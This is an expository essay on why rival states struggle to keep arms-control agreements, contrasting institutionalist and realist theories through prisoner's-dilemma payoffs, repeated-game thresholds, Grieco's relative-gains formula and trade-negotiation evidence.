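# Cooperation between rivals: institutionalist theory, relative gains and how long arms-control regimes last

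## Why rivals find it hard to keep agreements

Institutionalism is a school of thought in international relations that explains how states keep agreements without a government above them to enforce the terms. Arms control is its hardest test because a state that trusts the wrong partner may lose a war, whereas in a trade agreement it would lose income. Each side therefore watches for signs that the other is cheating or gaining more from the agreement.

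World military spending rose for the eleventh year in a row in 2025, to $2,887 billion, or about 2.5 percent of world GDP, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets. Some of that money paid for wars already under way (Ukraine spent roughly 40 percent of its GDP on its military), and no arms treaty would have saved it. But much of the rest paid for forces that rivals hold against each other. If two such rivals cut their forces in step, the balance between them would stay about the same and both would save money.

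Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that arming is puzzling for the same reason war is. The two sides could have negotiated the eventual settlement at the start and saved the money they spent on weapons. They seldom do, and Coe and Vaynman attribute this mainly to the monitoring that a deal would need. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. That count is generous because it includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

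### Anarchy, cooperation and regimes

The usual explanation starts from anarchy, which here means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce their promises, not disorder. Oye writes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that nations live in "perpetual anarchy", and under it they have made tariff truces and arms treaties as well as fought wars. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of Japan before the Second World War. Japan needed supplies from abroad, and no international authority could guarantee them in wartime, which was part of the reason for its drive into China and Southeast Asia. Even a state that would prefer to keep existing borders may seek more territory if it cannot count on what lies outside them.

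*After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984), which did much to set out institutionalist theory, distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In *harmony*, each state's policies already help the others reach their goals, even though each state sets its policies without considering the others. When harmony is missing, states can *cooperate* by adjusting their policies to one another so that each ends up better off. If no state tries to adjust, Keohane calls this *discord*.

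Keohane's example is trade among friendly countries. Open trade benefits every country in the aggregate, but cheap imports hurt particular industries, and governments protect the ones with political influence, which pushes costs onto foreigners. Because even friendly countries' interests don't automatically align, their governments have to bargain, and that bargaining is cooperation. Cooperation therefore presupposes at least a potential conflict, but it requires neither friendship nor equal gains. A treaty limiting the missiles that Norway aims at Denmark would be easy to keep, but it would serve no purpose because Norway doesn't threaten Denmark.

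States rarely bargain over each decision from scratch. They usually work within a *regime*, the set of rules, procedures and shared expectations that governs conduct on one issue, whether or not these are written into a treaty. The nuclear nonproliferation regime rests on the principle that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous and the norm that members should not contribute to it. Its more specific rules and procedures are based on these. Keohane regards regimes as arrangements that states enter for selfish reasons, not as an early form of world government, and expects the most powerful members to shape them.

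*Arms control* is agreed restraint between potential enemies on the numbers, types, testing or use of weapons. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, whose 1961 definition became standard in the field, said its purposes were to make war less likely, limit the violence if war comes, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, shows how little trust arms control requires. According to Vaynman, President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel three months earlier with a list of unsettled points. The top item was how to make sure the Soviets complied, and the advisers were still arguing over whether the new leaders in Moscow meant to cooperate at all.

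A state can judge such an agreement in two ways. Its *absolute gain* is what it gets compared with having no agreement, such as the money a navy saved under the limits on capital ships (the largest warships) between the world wars. Its *relative gain* is what it gets compared with what its rival gets. Stein (1990), in *Why Nations Cooperate*, illustrates the difference with the missile estimates that reached the Kennedy administration in early 1961. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union had 600 to 800 intercontinental missiles, the CIA said 450, and the Navy said 200. The number of American missiles was the same whichever estimate was right, but officials wanted to know whether the United States was ahead or behind, and that depended on the Soviet number.

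### The security dilemma

Rivals can end up in an arms race even if neither wants anything the other has, because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis calls this the *security dilemma*. It is rare in private life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbours less safe.

Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid a foreign coast, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that the two fleets were not comparable. He argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because Germany's navy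 was an anti-British instrument, but the British tended to forget that they could seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel. Like most real cases, this one was therefore not purely a matter of innocent parties frightening each other.

Japan's recent military spending shows the same difficulty. It rose by 9.7 percent in 2025, and SIPRI attributes the wider build-up to worries about China and North Korea. Much of the procurement money went to long-range strike weapons, including cruise missiles. Japan could use these missiles either to respond to an attack or to start one, and its neighbors have only its word about which it intends.

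Jervis uses Rousseau's story of the stag hunt to show how fear alone can wreck an agreement. If every hunter stays at his post, they trap a stag and all eat well. A hunter who runs after a passing rabbit gets a smaller meal and leaves the others with nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so the only reason to leave is the suspicion that someone else will. States find this suspicion hard to dispel because leaders who sincerely want peace cannot guarantee that their successors will want it too.

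### One round between two arming states

Most arms races look worse than a stag hunt because each side is tempted to cheat as well as afraid of being cheated. The standard model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor questions separately. In Keohane's version, each gets thirty days if both stay silent and a year if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets five years. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve a year.

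Two states, A and B, can face the same problem as the suspects. They have agreed to limit their weapons, and each must decide whether to keep to the limit or arm without seeing the other's choice. If both keep to the limit, each gets 3. If both arm, each gets 1. If only one arms, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
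| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B keeps the agreement, state A gets a payoff of 5 by arming and 3 by keeping it too. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by keeping the agreement. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both arm and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had kept the agreement. Neither can fix this alone, because a state that disarms by itself drops from 1 to 0.

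In a single round, only the order of the payoffs matters, as Oye notes, so a payoff of 50 for cheating would lead to the same result as a payoff of 5. The usual definition also requires mutual restraint to be better than an even chance of cheating or being cheated. This holds here because 3 is more than 2.5, the average of 5 and 0.

Solemn promises between A and B would not help in this game, because they do not change the payoffs. If A believes B's promise to hold back, A still does best by arming and collecting the 5. A penalty would help. Suppose an outside body could fine any state that arms, and the fine were worth slightly more than 2. Arming would then bring less than 3 against a rival that holds back and less than −1 against a rival that arms, so holding back would be the better choice in both cases. Keohane illustrates this with the Mafia. If both suspects are members, one who confesses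 can expect the others to kill him, so silence becomes the sensible choice. Courts enforce commercial contracts in a similar way, with milder penalties. Under anarchy, states have no such body to call on, so the payoffs still favour arming.

There is some evidence that officials think this way. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, but it would still be better off than if Russia had built alone. The memorandum therefore favored building the railway. It never mentioned the possibility of neither side building. One memorandum is thin evidence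 about states in general, but the omission matters because the model assumes that both players can see that outcome, which is worth 3 to each.

Officials disagree about how bad it would be to cooperate while a rival cheats. Jervis thinks fear of this outcome drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and he cites the American dispute over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that coming second meant almost certain catastrophe. A state that can withstand being cheated has time to see what its rival does, but one that cannot will treat an ambiguous sign as a reason to arm.

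The argument so far covers only a single round, but military budgets come up every year. A state that expects to deal with the same rival again has to weigh what it gains by breaking an agreement now against the rival's restraint, which it may lose later. Institutionalists begin their reply with this point.

### When there is nothing to agree on

The prisoner's dilemma is a sad story, but it does contain a bargain worth having. Some contests don't. Suppose A and B care only about who is ahead, so that each counts nothing except its own payoff minus the other's. The same four outcomes then look like this:

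| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, +5 |
| **A arms** | +5, −5 | 0, 0 |

When each state subtracts its rival's payoff from its own, the value of mutual restraint falls from 3 to 0 for each, and the value of mutual arming falls from 1 to 0. Arming is still the better choice whatever the other state does, so both behave as before, but they no longer lose anything by arming. The payoffs in every box add up to zero, so one side can gain only if the other loses, and no treaty can make both better off.

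Stein, who works through this transformation, thinks that states in an arms race do compare themselves in this way, since the purpose of a race is to come out ahead. That seems right, but the table applies in full only if a state doesn't care how much money it spends or how much danger it runs, provided its rival spends and risks as much. Hardly any government is that indifferent. Most give some weight both to a rival's gains (realists write this weight as a coefficient, *k*) and to their own spending and danger. The number of states matters too. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two competitors.

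Most real rivalries therefore lie somewhere between the two tables. This makes them hard for outsiders to interpret, because an arms race between states that would both prefer a treaty looks much like one in which at least one side prefers the race. Oye calls the second case *Deadlock*, and he passes on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that observers who see conflict should suspect Deadlock before asking why the parties failed to reach a bargain.

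### Three positions

Institutionalists hold that many rivals could reach a bargain that benefits both sides, but miss it because they lack information and cannot trust each other's promises. Rules and monitoring can provide enough information and trust to make restraint worthwhile, even for a selfish state.

Realists argue that a state with no one to protect it must consider who gains more from an agreement, since a partner that grows stronger may become a threat. They expect cooperation to be rare and usually temporary, and they doubt that institutions do much to change this.

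Bargaining theorists ask what makes a rival's gain dangerous. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) looks for the answer in the constraints states face rather than in fixed preferences. In Fearon's (2018) model, from *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, arms strengthen a state's position in disputes as well as in war, and the option of attacking restricts how far rivals can limit their competition.

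Despite their disagreements, all three camps assume anarchy and self-interested states. Keohane deliberately adopted the realists' picture of the rational, egoistic state to show that their pessimism does not follow from it. According to Jervis, in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, realists and institutionalists disagree about how much conflict is unnecessary, not about how much there is. Miller (2025), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, makes a strong objection to both sides, which is that anarchy is constant and so cannot explain why some agreements hold while others fail.

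## The institutionalist case: rules and information make restraint pay

States A and B could not rely on each other's promises in a single round, but they can do better if they expect to meet again. Suppose they set their military budgets every year, with no foreseeable end, and the payoffs stay the same: 3 each if both show restraint, 1 each if both arm, and, if only one arms, 5 for that state and 0 for the other.

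States value later payoffs less than present ones. The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. If δ is 0.9 and each round lasts a year, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 today if it comes next year and 8.1 if it comes in two years. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the dealings will break off. Oye expects leaders in their final term to discount the future more than leaders who are running again. The *shadow of the future* is the influence of expected later dealings on present choices, and it is longer when δ is higher.

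### The repeated game

Suppose B holds back as long as A does, but will arm in every later year if A ever arms. A can keep the agreement and collect 3 a year, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. Or A can arm, collect 5 this year, and get 1 in every year after that because both sides will be arming. That is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

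3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If A arms, it gains an extra 2 this year but loses 2 in every later year. If A values each year at least half as much as the year before, the losses at least cancel the gain. B's response takes the place of a fine from an outside body. B's threat to arm is believable because, once A is arming every year, B gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back.

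The size of the payoffs now matters as well as their order. Raising the payoff for cheating from 5 to 50 made no difference in a single round, but here it increases the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.96. Making the arms race less unpleasant also raises the threshold. If mutual arming were worth 2 instead of 1, A would need a δ of at least 0.67.

B's plan is severe, since B also loses 2 a year by arming forever. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who studied the repeated game, favored a milder strategy called *tit for tat*, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's previous move. Keohane reports Axelrod's finding that it does well in many situations if the players value the future enough. But because B forgives under tit for tat, A could arm one year, hold back the next while B retaliates, and then arm again, receiving 5 and 0 in turn. With these payoffs, steady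 restraint matches or beats that only if δ is at least two-thirds.

A well-known objection is that if both states knew which year would be the last, each would arm in that year, since there would be no later round in which the other could punish it. Neither would then gain from restraint the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the agreement would fail from the start. Oye thinks the objection has limited importance in world politics, because governments seldom know when the last round will come.

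Two states with a high δ can still end up in an arms race. If B arms every year whatever A does, A does best by arming too, however patient it is. Repetition makes mutual restraint a stable outcome, but mutual arming remains stable as well.

### Cheating that goes unseen

So far B has noticed A's cheating at once and answered it the following year. Weapons programs are often secret, so suppose instead that A collects its 5 for *m* rounds before B responds. A then gains an extra 2 in each of those rounds and loses 2 in every round afterward. The gains are worth 2(1 − δᵐ)/(1 − δ) today and the losses 2δᵐ/(1 − δ). The losses are at least as large as the gains only if

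δᵐ ≥ 0.5

| Rounds before B responds (*m*) | Lowest δ at which A keeps the agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

A state with a δ of 0.8 will keep an agreement if its rival would respond after three rounds, since 0.8³ is 0.51, but will break it if the response would take four, since 0.8⁴ is 0.41. An inspection arrangement that cut the delay from four rounds to three would therefore make the agreement hold, even though the inspectors could only report violations to B, not punish them.

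The central institutionalist argument is that the parties to a treaty can often enforce it themselves if they detect violations soon enough, even though under anarchy no world police force will enforce it for them.

In the model, B never mistakes innocent conduct for cheating, but real governments can. Oye points out that states may lack both a clear definition of a violation and a reliable way to detect one. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, held markedly different views of what would violate the terms of détente, the easing of tensions they agreed on in the 1970s. If B answers a false alarm by arming forever, it destroys an agreement that both sides were keeping. Better information therefore protects honest states from retaliation as well as exposing cheats.

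### What institutions do

Keohane reaches a similar conclusion from economics. Suppose soot from a paint factory falls on a laundry's outdoor washing. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, and the laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to stop, and both gain. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that such bargains can solve these problems without a government directing them. But Coase assumed a legal framework, perfect information and costless bargaining, and world politics has none of these. Keohane argues that if the lack of these conditions makes states miss deals that would benefit both sides, states have a selfish reason to build institutions that partly supply them.

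An institution can define what counts as cheating. During the Cold War, Japan and NATO members wanted to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union, but they disagreed about which goods were useful. Their coordinating committee, CoCom, kept an agreed list of prohibited exports. According to Oye, the list also spared members from retaliating over sales that fell outside it. An arms treaty that limits each side to a set number of launchers has the same advantage over a promise to "show restraint".

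Monitoring deals with the fact that each state knows more about its own conduct than its rival does. Keohane compares this to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, so they offer less than a good car is worth, and the owners of good cars don't sell. A government that means to keep a treaty can be in the same position as those owners. Its rival discounts its promise because an insincere government would say the same thing. Keohane thinks open governments have an advantage, despite their leaks and mixed messages, because foreigners can see how firmly they support an agreement. He also cites Schelling's argument that if the Soviets suspected the United States of planning a surprise attack, a truthful denial would not be enough, and the Americans would need some way to authenticate the facts.

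Institutions also make bargaining easier. A standing organization gives negotiators a place to meet and a staff who can propose terms, and they can rely on its existing rules instead of arguing over first principles each time. Once governments have set it up, each additional issue takes less effort to settle. This is one reason Keohane expects regimes to be easier to maintain than to create, and to outlast the conditions that produced them. In theory, bargaining can also be too easy. If three or more parties can switch partners freely, some coalition may always be able to lure a member away from the current deal, so that no deal lasts.

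A state loses more by cheating when issues are linked. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a discriminatory tariff deal breached the trade rules as a whole, and other members could justifiably retaliate. In the repeated game, if arming also made A lose some trade with B worth 1 a year, A would lose 3 in each later year instead of 2, and the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, give an example from the Falklands War of 1982, when Britain wanted its European partners to keep up sanctions against Argentina. Each partner could have profited by trading while the others held back. Martin found that the European Community helped reduce the fear that others would do this, but mattered more because it linked the sanctions to a separate dispute over budget contributions. Outside the Community, Britain got significant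 support only from Commonwealth countries and the United States, and American support came after the fighting had begun.

Reputation is a looser kind of linkage. A used-car dealer who is known in town can charge more than a stranger with a newspaper advertisement, because buyers know the dealer has something to lose. Regimes give governments standards for judging one another, so a breach on one issue affects what others will agree to later. Keohane uses this to explain why governments obey rules that hurt them on the issue at hand. The United States followed the postwar monetary rules for several years while they restricted its freedom of action. But the value of a reputation has limits, since the United States broke those rules unilaterally on August 15, 1971.

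An institution can also help rivals choose among several possible agreements. Suppose A and B would both prefer any common ceiling on missiles to an unlimited race, but A wants the ceiling at 1,000 and B wants it at 500. They may fail to agree even if neither wants to cheat. Keohane and Martin argue that an institution can make one outcome stand out as the obvious choice, which game theorists call a *focal point*. In their account, the European Court of Justice did this for members of the European Union. A court that member states have accepted is very different from a missile negotiation, though, and Keohane and Martin acknowledge that early institutionalist work gave too little attention to disputes over the terms of cooperation.

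### Interests, time and numbers

Institutions can't fully explain cooperation, because they need some cooperation to begin with. In the essay that closed the 1985 collection Oye introduced, Axelrod and Keohane use three conditions that affect how likely cooperation is: how far the parties' interests coincide, how long the shadow of the future is, and how many parties there are.

Shared interests depend on the payoffs. Restraint is more likely when mutual restraint is much better than mutual arming, and when cheating is not much better than being cheated. Governments can change some of these payoffs themselves. A state that buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones gains less from a surprise attack, and its rival has less to fear. A state can also station troops on an ally's frontier as hostages to its promise to defend that ally. But a state that limits its own ability to cheat may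 also make itself easier to exploit.

For the shadow of the future to encourage cooperation, rivals must expect to keep dealing with each other, and the payoffs must stay roughly the same from one round to the next. Oye considers the second condition restrictive. A small increase in this year's budget barely changes next year's choices, but a successful surprise attack changes them so much that a state considering one is closer to playing a single round. Negotiators can sometimes lengthen the shadow of the future by dividing a large transaction into small ones, as when states disarm in stages. A single exchange of $30 billion for a billion barrels of oil tempts whichever side receives its part first to cheat, while a series of small payments and deliveries gives both sides a reason to continue.

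Cooperation gets harder as the number of parties grows, because there are more interests to reconcile and a greater chance that one government is reckless, badly informed or too weak at home to keep its word. Retaliation also becomes harder to aim at one party. If twenty prisoners are under suspicion and one confesses, the others can punish him only by confessing later themselves, which hurts everyone who stayed silent. Oye contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments had to find a way out, with July 1914, when a response to one member of an alliance was a response to all of them. Snidal's result that relative gains matter less among many states is therefore only partly encouraging, since enforcement gets harder as the numbers grow. Regimes can help by singling out the violator for punishment.

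Governments can also fail to carry out a strategy that they understand. Tit for tat requires a state to change course whenever its rival does. Arms manufacturers and defense planners tend to resist canceling a weapon, even if the cancellation is the agreed reward for a rival's restraint, and a leader may find it easier to win domestic support for a fixed policy. Axelrod and Keohane conclude that institutions work best by reinforcing this kind of reciprocity, and they do not expect institutions to replace it.

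### From trade to weapons

Keohane developed the theory mainly to explain trade, money and oil among rich market economies. Axelrod and Keohane thought a single framework could also cover security, and Keohane and Martin repeat the claim. Realists often argue that a state must plan for the worst because it can't know what others intend. Keohane and Martin reply that, if so, information should be more valuable in security than elsewhere, because it lets a state stop guarding against dangers that don't exist.

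That seems right, but the threshold in the repeated game leaves out a payoff that is important for weapons, the 0 that B gets while A cheats. The threshold depends only on the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1. A's calculation is therefore the same whether that 0 stands for a bad year for exporters or the loss of a war, but B's is not.

Lipson, in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, traces the difference between the two fields largely to how much a state loses when its partner cheats. A country whose partner breaks a trade agreement usually loses some sales, notices, and raises its own tariffs. A state that has disarmed while its rival secretly armed may suffer grave losses immediately. Lipson notes that tit for tat depends on prompt retaliation, and that monitoring is a recurrent obstacle in security. Opponents of SALT II, the American–Soviet treaty of 1979 on strategic weapons,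 stressed the difficulty of checking compliance. He also observes that cooperation on strategic weapons became harder when it was most needed, as each side grew more afraid of a first strike.

The detection-delay formula assumes that B can still respond after *m* rounds. The *response window* is the time a state has to detect and answer a rapid or secret move beyond the limits before the advantage becomes decisive. If cheating stays hidden for longer than that, B can no longer punish A, and no value of δ is high enough to sustain the agreement. Better monitoring can still save the agreement, but only if it makes the delay shorter than the window. In trade the window is usually too long to matter.

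Jervis (1978) identifies conditions that ease the problem. Cooperation is more likely if being exploited does a state little harm, if exploiting others gains it little, and if each side expects the other to cooperate. It also helps if defense has the advantage over attack and if defensive forces look different from offensive ones. These conditions let a cheated state survive longer or make cheating easier to recognize. Geography and technology influence both, so negotiators can change them only in part.

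A lasting security regime requires more, and in later work Jervis set out four conditions for one. The great powers must prefer a regulated order to one in which each acts alone, which means being reasonably satisfied with the status quo. Each must believe that the others also value mutual security. None can think that expansion is the best way to be safe, and all must see war and pursuing security alone as costly.

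His clearest case is the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers restrained themselves after defeating Napoleon and expected the others to do the same. As Oye summarizes Jervis's account, the Concert lasted from 1815 to 1854, while similar attempts collapsed after both world wars. Jervis did not count American–Soviet relations in the early 1980s as a regime, because their rules mostly reflected each side's power and immediate interests. The four conditions are demanding, because states that meet them all have already settled much of what makes rivals dangerous to each other. A single arms treaty can probably survive without meeting all of them.

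### Unequal gains

John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, objected that institutionalists worry about cheating and neglect the danger that a partner will gain more. Keohane and Martin answer that the importance of relative gains varies, depending partly on how many major states there are and whether military technology favors attack or defense. Where relative gains do matter, they argue, institutions may become more useful, because states need to know who is gaining what.

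Suppose A suspects that a treaty saves B twice as much money as it saves A, and that B is spending the difference on other forces. An institution that discloses both sides' military spending lets A check. If the suspicion is false, A can stay in the treaty. If it is true, the parties can adjust the terms or compensate A on another issue, so that the gains even out over time. Keohane and Martin's own example is the disclosure of spending and capabilities among members of an alliance.

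This is a good answer to the charge that the theory has nothing to offer on relative gains, but a weaker reason to expect rivals to cooperate. Disclosure calms a state only if its fears are exaggerated, and accurate figures could just as easily confirm that B is pulling ahead. Rivals also lack some of the reasons allies have to show each other their forces. Compensation requires B to give up some of its advantage, and B may refuse if it values that advantage for military reasons. Keohane and Martin leave open the question of when institutions can supply reliable enough information for this purpose, and call answering it a crucial step for their research.

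The argument that institutions can affect behavior is better supported. Ronald Mitchell's study of oil pollution at sea found that compliance depended on the kind of rule. Rules about the tanks ships could carry greatly reduced deliberate discharges. This fits the theory well, since an inspector can check a tank in port, but a captain can dump oil unseen at night. John Duffield found that NATO's rules helped keep its members' conventional forces at stable levels, which theories based only on the distribution of power could not explain.

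Neither case involves enemies limiting the weapons they aim at each other. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, as Keohane and Martin acknowledge. States build institutions where they already expect to benefit from cooperation, so a link between institutions and cooperation may partly reflect the interests that produced both. Keohane and Martin suggest looking at cases in which power and interests changed quickly while the institutions stayed the same.

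### What institutionalists do not claim

Keohane does not think every successful regime is good for the world. Cartels and military alliances are forms of cooperation that members often design to disadvantage outsiders. Keohane (1988) adds in *International Institutions* that predatory governments can cooperate in aggression. States may also join a regime because a stronger state has left them with worse alternatives. After the Second World War, some British officials accepted American plans for trade and money as necessary despite their drawbacks.

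The theory also does not imply that states will build every institution that would benefit them. The difficulties and suspicions that block an arms treaty can also stop states from creating a body to monitor it. An existing institution may have arisen for reasons other than its current function, and a different design might have worked better.

Institutionalists accept that power limits what rules can do. Keohane and Martin argue that institutions matter in combination with power and interests, and that their effects vary with both. They don't claim that NATO would have kept Europe stable under all conditions, or that institutions always make war less likely. They agree that an institution will not matter if only two states exist and their interests are completely opposed.

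## The realist case: a partner's larger gain is a danger

Realists expect that some rivals would refuse to sign an arms treaty even if inspectors could catch every violation on the day it happened, because the state that gained more from the treaty might later use its extra strength against the one that gained less. On the institutionalist account, such inspections would remove most of the difficulty, since neither side could benefit much from cheating.

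Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of modern structural realism, that an insecure state considering a profitable deal has to ask who will gain more, not only whether both sides will gain. This matters even if neither side is aggressive, as long as each is unsure what the other would do with the extra strength.

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, used this argument to attack institutionalism, accusing its supporters of misunderstanding what anarchy does to states. According to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, an unsigned set of study notes on Grieco's work, institutionalists take anarchy to mean that no one enforces rules, while realists take it to mean also that no one protects a state from attack. A partner that keeps its word would be harmless if only an enforcer were missing, but without a protector,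 a state has reason to worry when even an honest partner grows stronger.

Grieco calls states "defensive positionalists" because they watch their position relative to others and mainly want to keep it from worsening. In a passage quoted in *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992), Grieco writes that a state will turn down, leave or sharply limit an arrangement that brings it large gains if it believes its partners are gaining more. An institution that stops cheating therefore removes one obstacle to cooperation but not this concern about relative gains.

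Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, reaches a harsher conclusion from five assumptions. States live under anarchy, have some means of hurting one another, can never be certain of one another's intentions, want to survive, and think strategically about how to do so. No single assumption makes states compete, but Mearsheimer argues that together they give every state reason to fear the others, rely on itself and seek as much relative power as it can get. Grieco's states try not to fall behind, while Mearsheimer's would like to get so far ahead that nobody could threaten them, a difference that matters for arms control.

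### Grieco's formula

Grieco expresses the argument as a utility function, which gives the value a state puts on an outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff and W is its partner's. The coefficient k is the amount of utility the state loses for each unit by which its partner gains more. If k is 0, the state cares only about its own payoff, which is how Grieco thinks institutionalists see it. As k grows, the gap between the payoffs outweighs the state's own payoff, and the contest comes to resemble one in which each state cares only about its lead.

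Grieco assumes k is above 0 even between allies, as Lieshout notes. According to Knowt, he expects it to be lower among long-term allies with a common enemy, and higher for a state in relative decline or where gains convert easily into military strength. Worries in one field can also prevent a deal in another. For example, the Open University suggests that China and the United States might forgo gains from trade because they are concerned about each other's position in security.

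Suppose an agreement would give A 3 and B 5, while each gets 1 without it. If A cared only about its own payoff, it would sign. Under Grieco's formula, the agreement is worth 3 − 2k to A, while having no agreement is still worth 1 because the two payoffs are equal. A therefore refuses if k is greater than 1.

| k | Agreement, for A | Agreement, for B | No agreement, for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
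| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 9 | 1 |

B favors the agreement at every value of k, so it has a reason to give A part of its payoff to get A to join. If B gave A 1, each would have 4, and A would sign whatever its k. A smaller transfer would often be enough. When k is 2, a transfer of 0.4 leaves A with 3.4 and B with 4.6, which makes A indifferent between signing and not signing.

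Grieco took an interest in such side payments, and Knowt mentions the subsidies that helped bring Ireland and Italy into the European Monetary System. But cash is poor compensation for a state worried about its rival's submarines. Grieco also favored escape clauses, which let a state join knowing that it can leave or renegotiate if the gap in gains becomes dangerous. His views here are close to those of Keohane and Martin, who argue that institutions can help even out gains.

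### Why equal treaties are also at risk

Many arms treaties set the same limits for both sides, so relative gains matter only if one side cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, a state that cheats while its rival complies gets 5 and the rival gets 0, a gap of 5. Under Grieco's formula, cheating is then worth 5 + 5k and being cheated is worth −5k. Mutual restraint is still worth 3 and mutual arming 1, because neither involves a gap.

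In the repeated game, A keeps the agreement if its discount factor is at least the extra gain from cheating divided by the difference between cheating and mutual arming:

δ ≥ (5 + 5k − 3)/(5 + 5k − 1) = (2 + 5k)/(4 + 5k)

If cheating goes unanswered for *m* rounds, δᵐ has to reach the same figure.

| k | Lowest δ if B responds after one round | Lowest δ if B responds after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
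| 0 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

A patient enough state will still keep an equal agreement at any of these values, so relative gains make cooperation more fragile here but don't rule it out. A state with a δ of 0.8 and a k of 0 will comply even if its rival would need three rounds to respond. If k is 1, it will comply only if the response comes after a single round, and if k is 2, it will cheat even then. Concern about relative gains makes cheating more tempting and faster detection more valuable in this case, although realists usually list cheating and relative gains as separate obstacles.

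This result depends on the formula giving equal weight to gaps in either state's favor. That fits poorly with the word "defensive", and Grieco himself wrote that gaps in a partner's favor matter more than gaps in a state's own favor. If A instead minds being behind but gets nothing extra from being ahead, cheating is worth 5 again and the threshold returns to 0.5 for any value of k.

For such a state, a higher k means a larger loss from trusting the wrong rival. Suppose A has a δ of 0.9 and doesn't know whether B will match its restraint or always arm. If B reciprocates, starting with restraint is worth 30 to A and arming at once is worth 14. If B always arms, starting with restraint leaves A 1 + 5k worse off than arming at once. A should therefore start with restraint if it thinks B is at least 6 percent likely to reciprocate when k is 0, 27 percent when k is 1, and 41 percent when k is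 2.

A defensive state therefore needs more reassurance before it signs an agreement, but not more policing afterward. The states Mearsheimer describes need both, because they expect a lead over their rivals to make them safer.

### The evidence from trade

Grieco tested his argument on trade. His book *Cooperation among Nations* (1990, reissued in 2018) uses archival material to trace how the United States and the European Community tried to reduce non-tariff barriers (obstacles to trade other than import taxes) through the 1980s. The Tokyo Round of world trade talks (1973–1979) had produced six codes on these barriers, and some worked much better than others.

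According to Knowt's summary, the codes worked well on customs valuation, import licensing and countervailing duties (charged to offset another country's subsidies). They worked badly on subsidies, while product standards, government purchasing and anti-dumping rules fell in between. The Community and the Americans cooperated on customs valuation, anti-dumping and countervailing duties, where the Community was content with its share. They quarreled over standards, purchasing and subsidies, where the Community expected the Americans to gain more.

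Government purchasing is the clearest example. The code opened some public contracts to foreign bidders, but the Community resisted extending it to state-owned companies. The United States had fewer of these, so extending the code would have opened a larger new market to American exporters than to European ones. On product standards, the Community read its obligations narrowly because it thought the code suited America's mix of federal and private standard-setting better than Europe's more centralized, government-run systems.

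Institutionalists would have expected a different pattern. They think repeated dealings help cooperation, yet the committees on subsidies and purchasing were the most active and had some of the poorest results. They also expect small groups to do better, but the purchasing code had the fewest members and only mixed success. However, a committee may also be busy because its members can't agree, so activity is a poor measure of the shadow of the future.

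Some of the Community's objections can be explained without relative gains. It expected American gains on farm subsidies to come at Europe's direct expense, and even a state with a k of 0 would refuse a deal that left it worse off. Its objection to counting value-added tax in the value of a contract, raised in the purchasing talks, was mainly about fairness within Europe. Tax rates differed among its members, so some would have had to open more of their markets than others.

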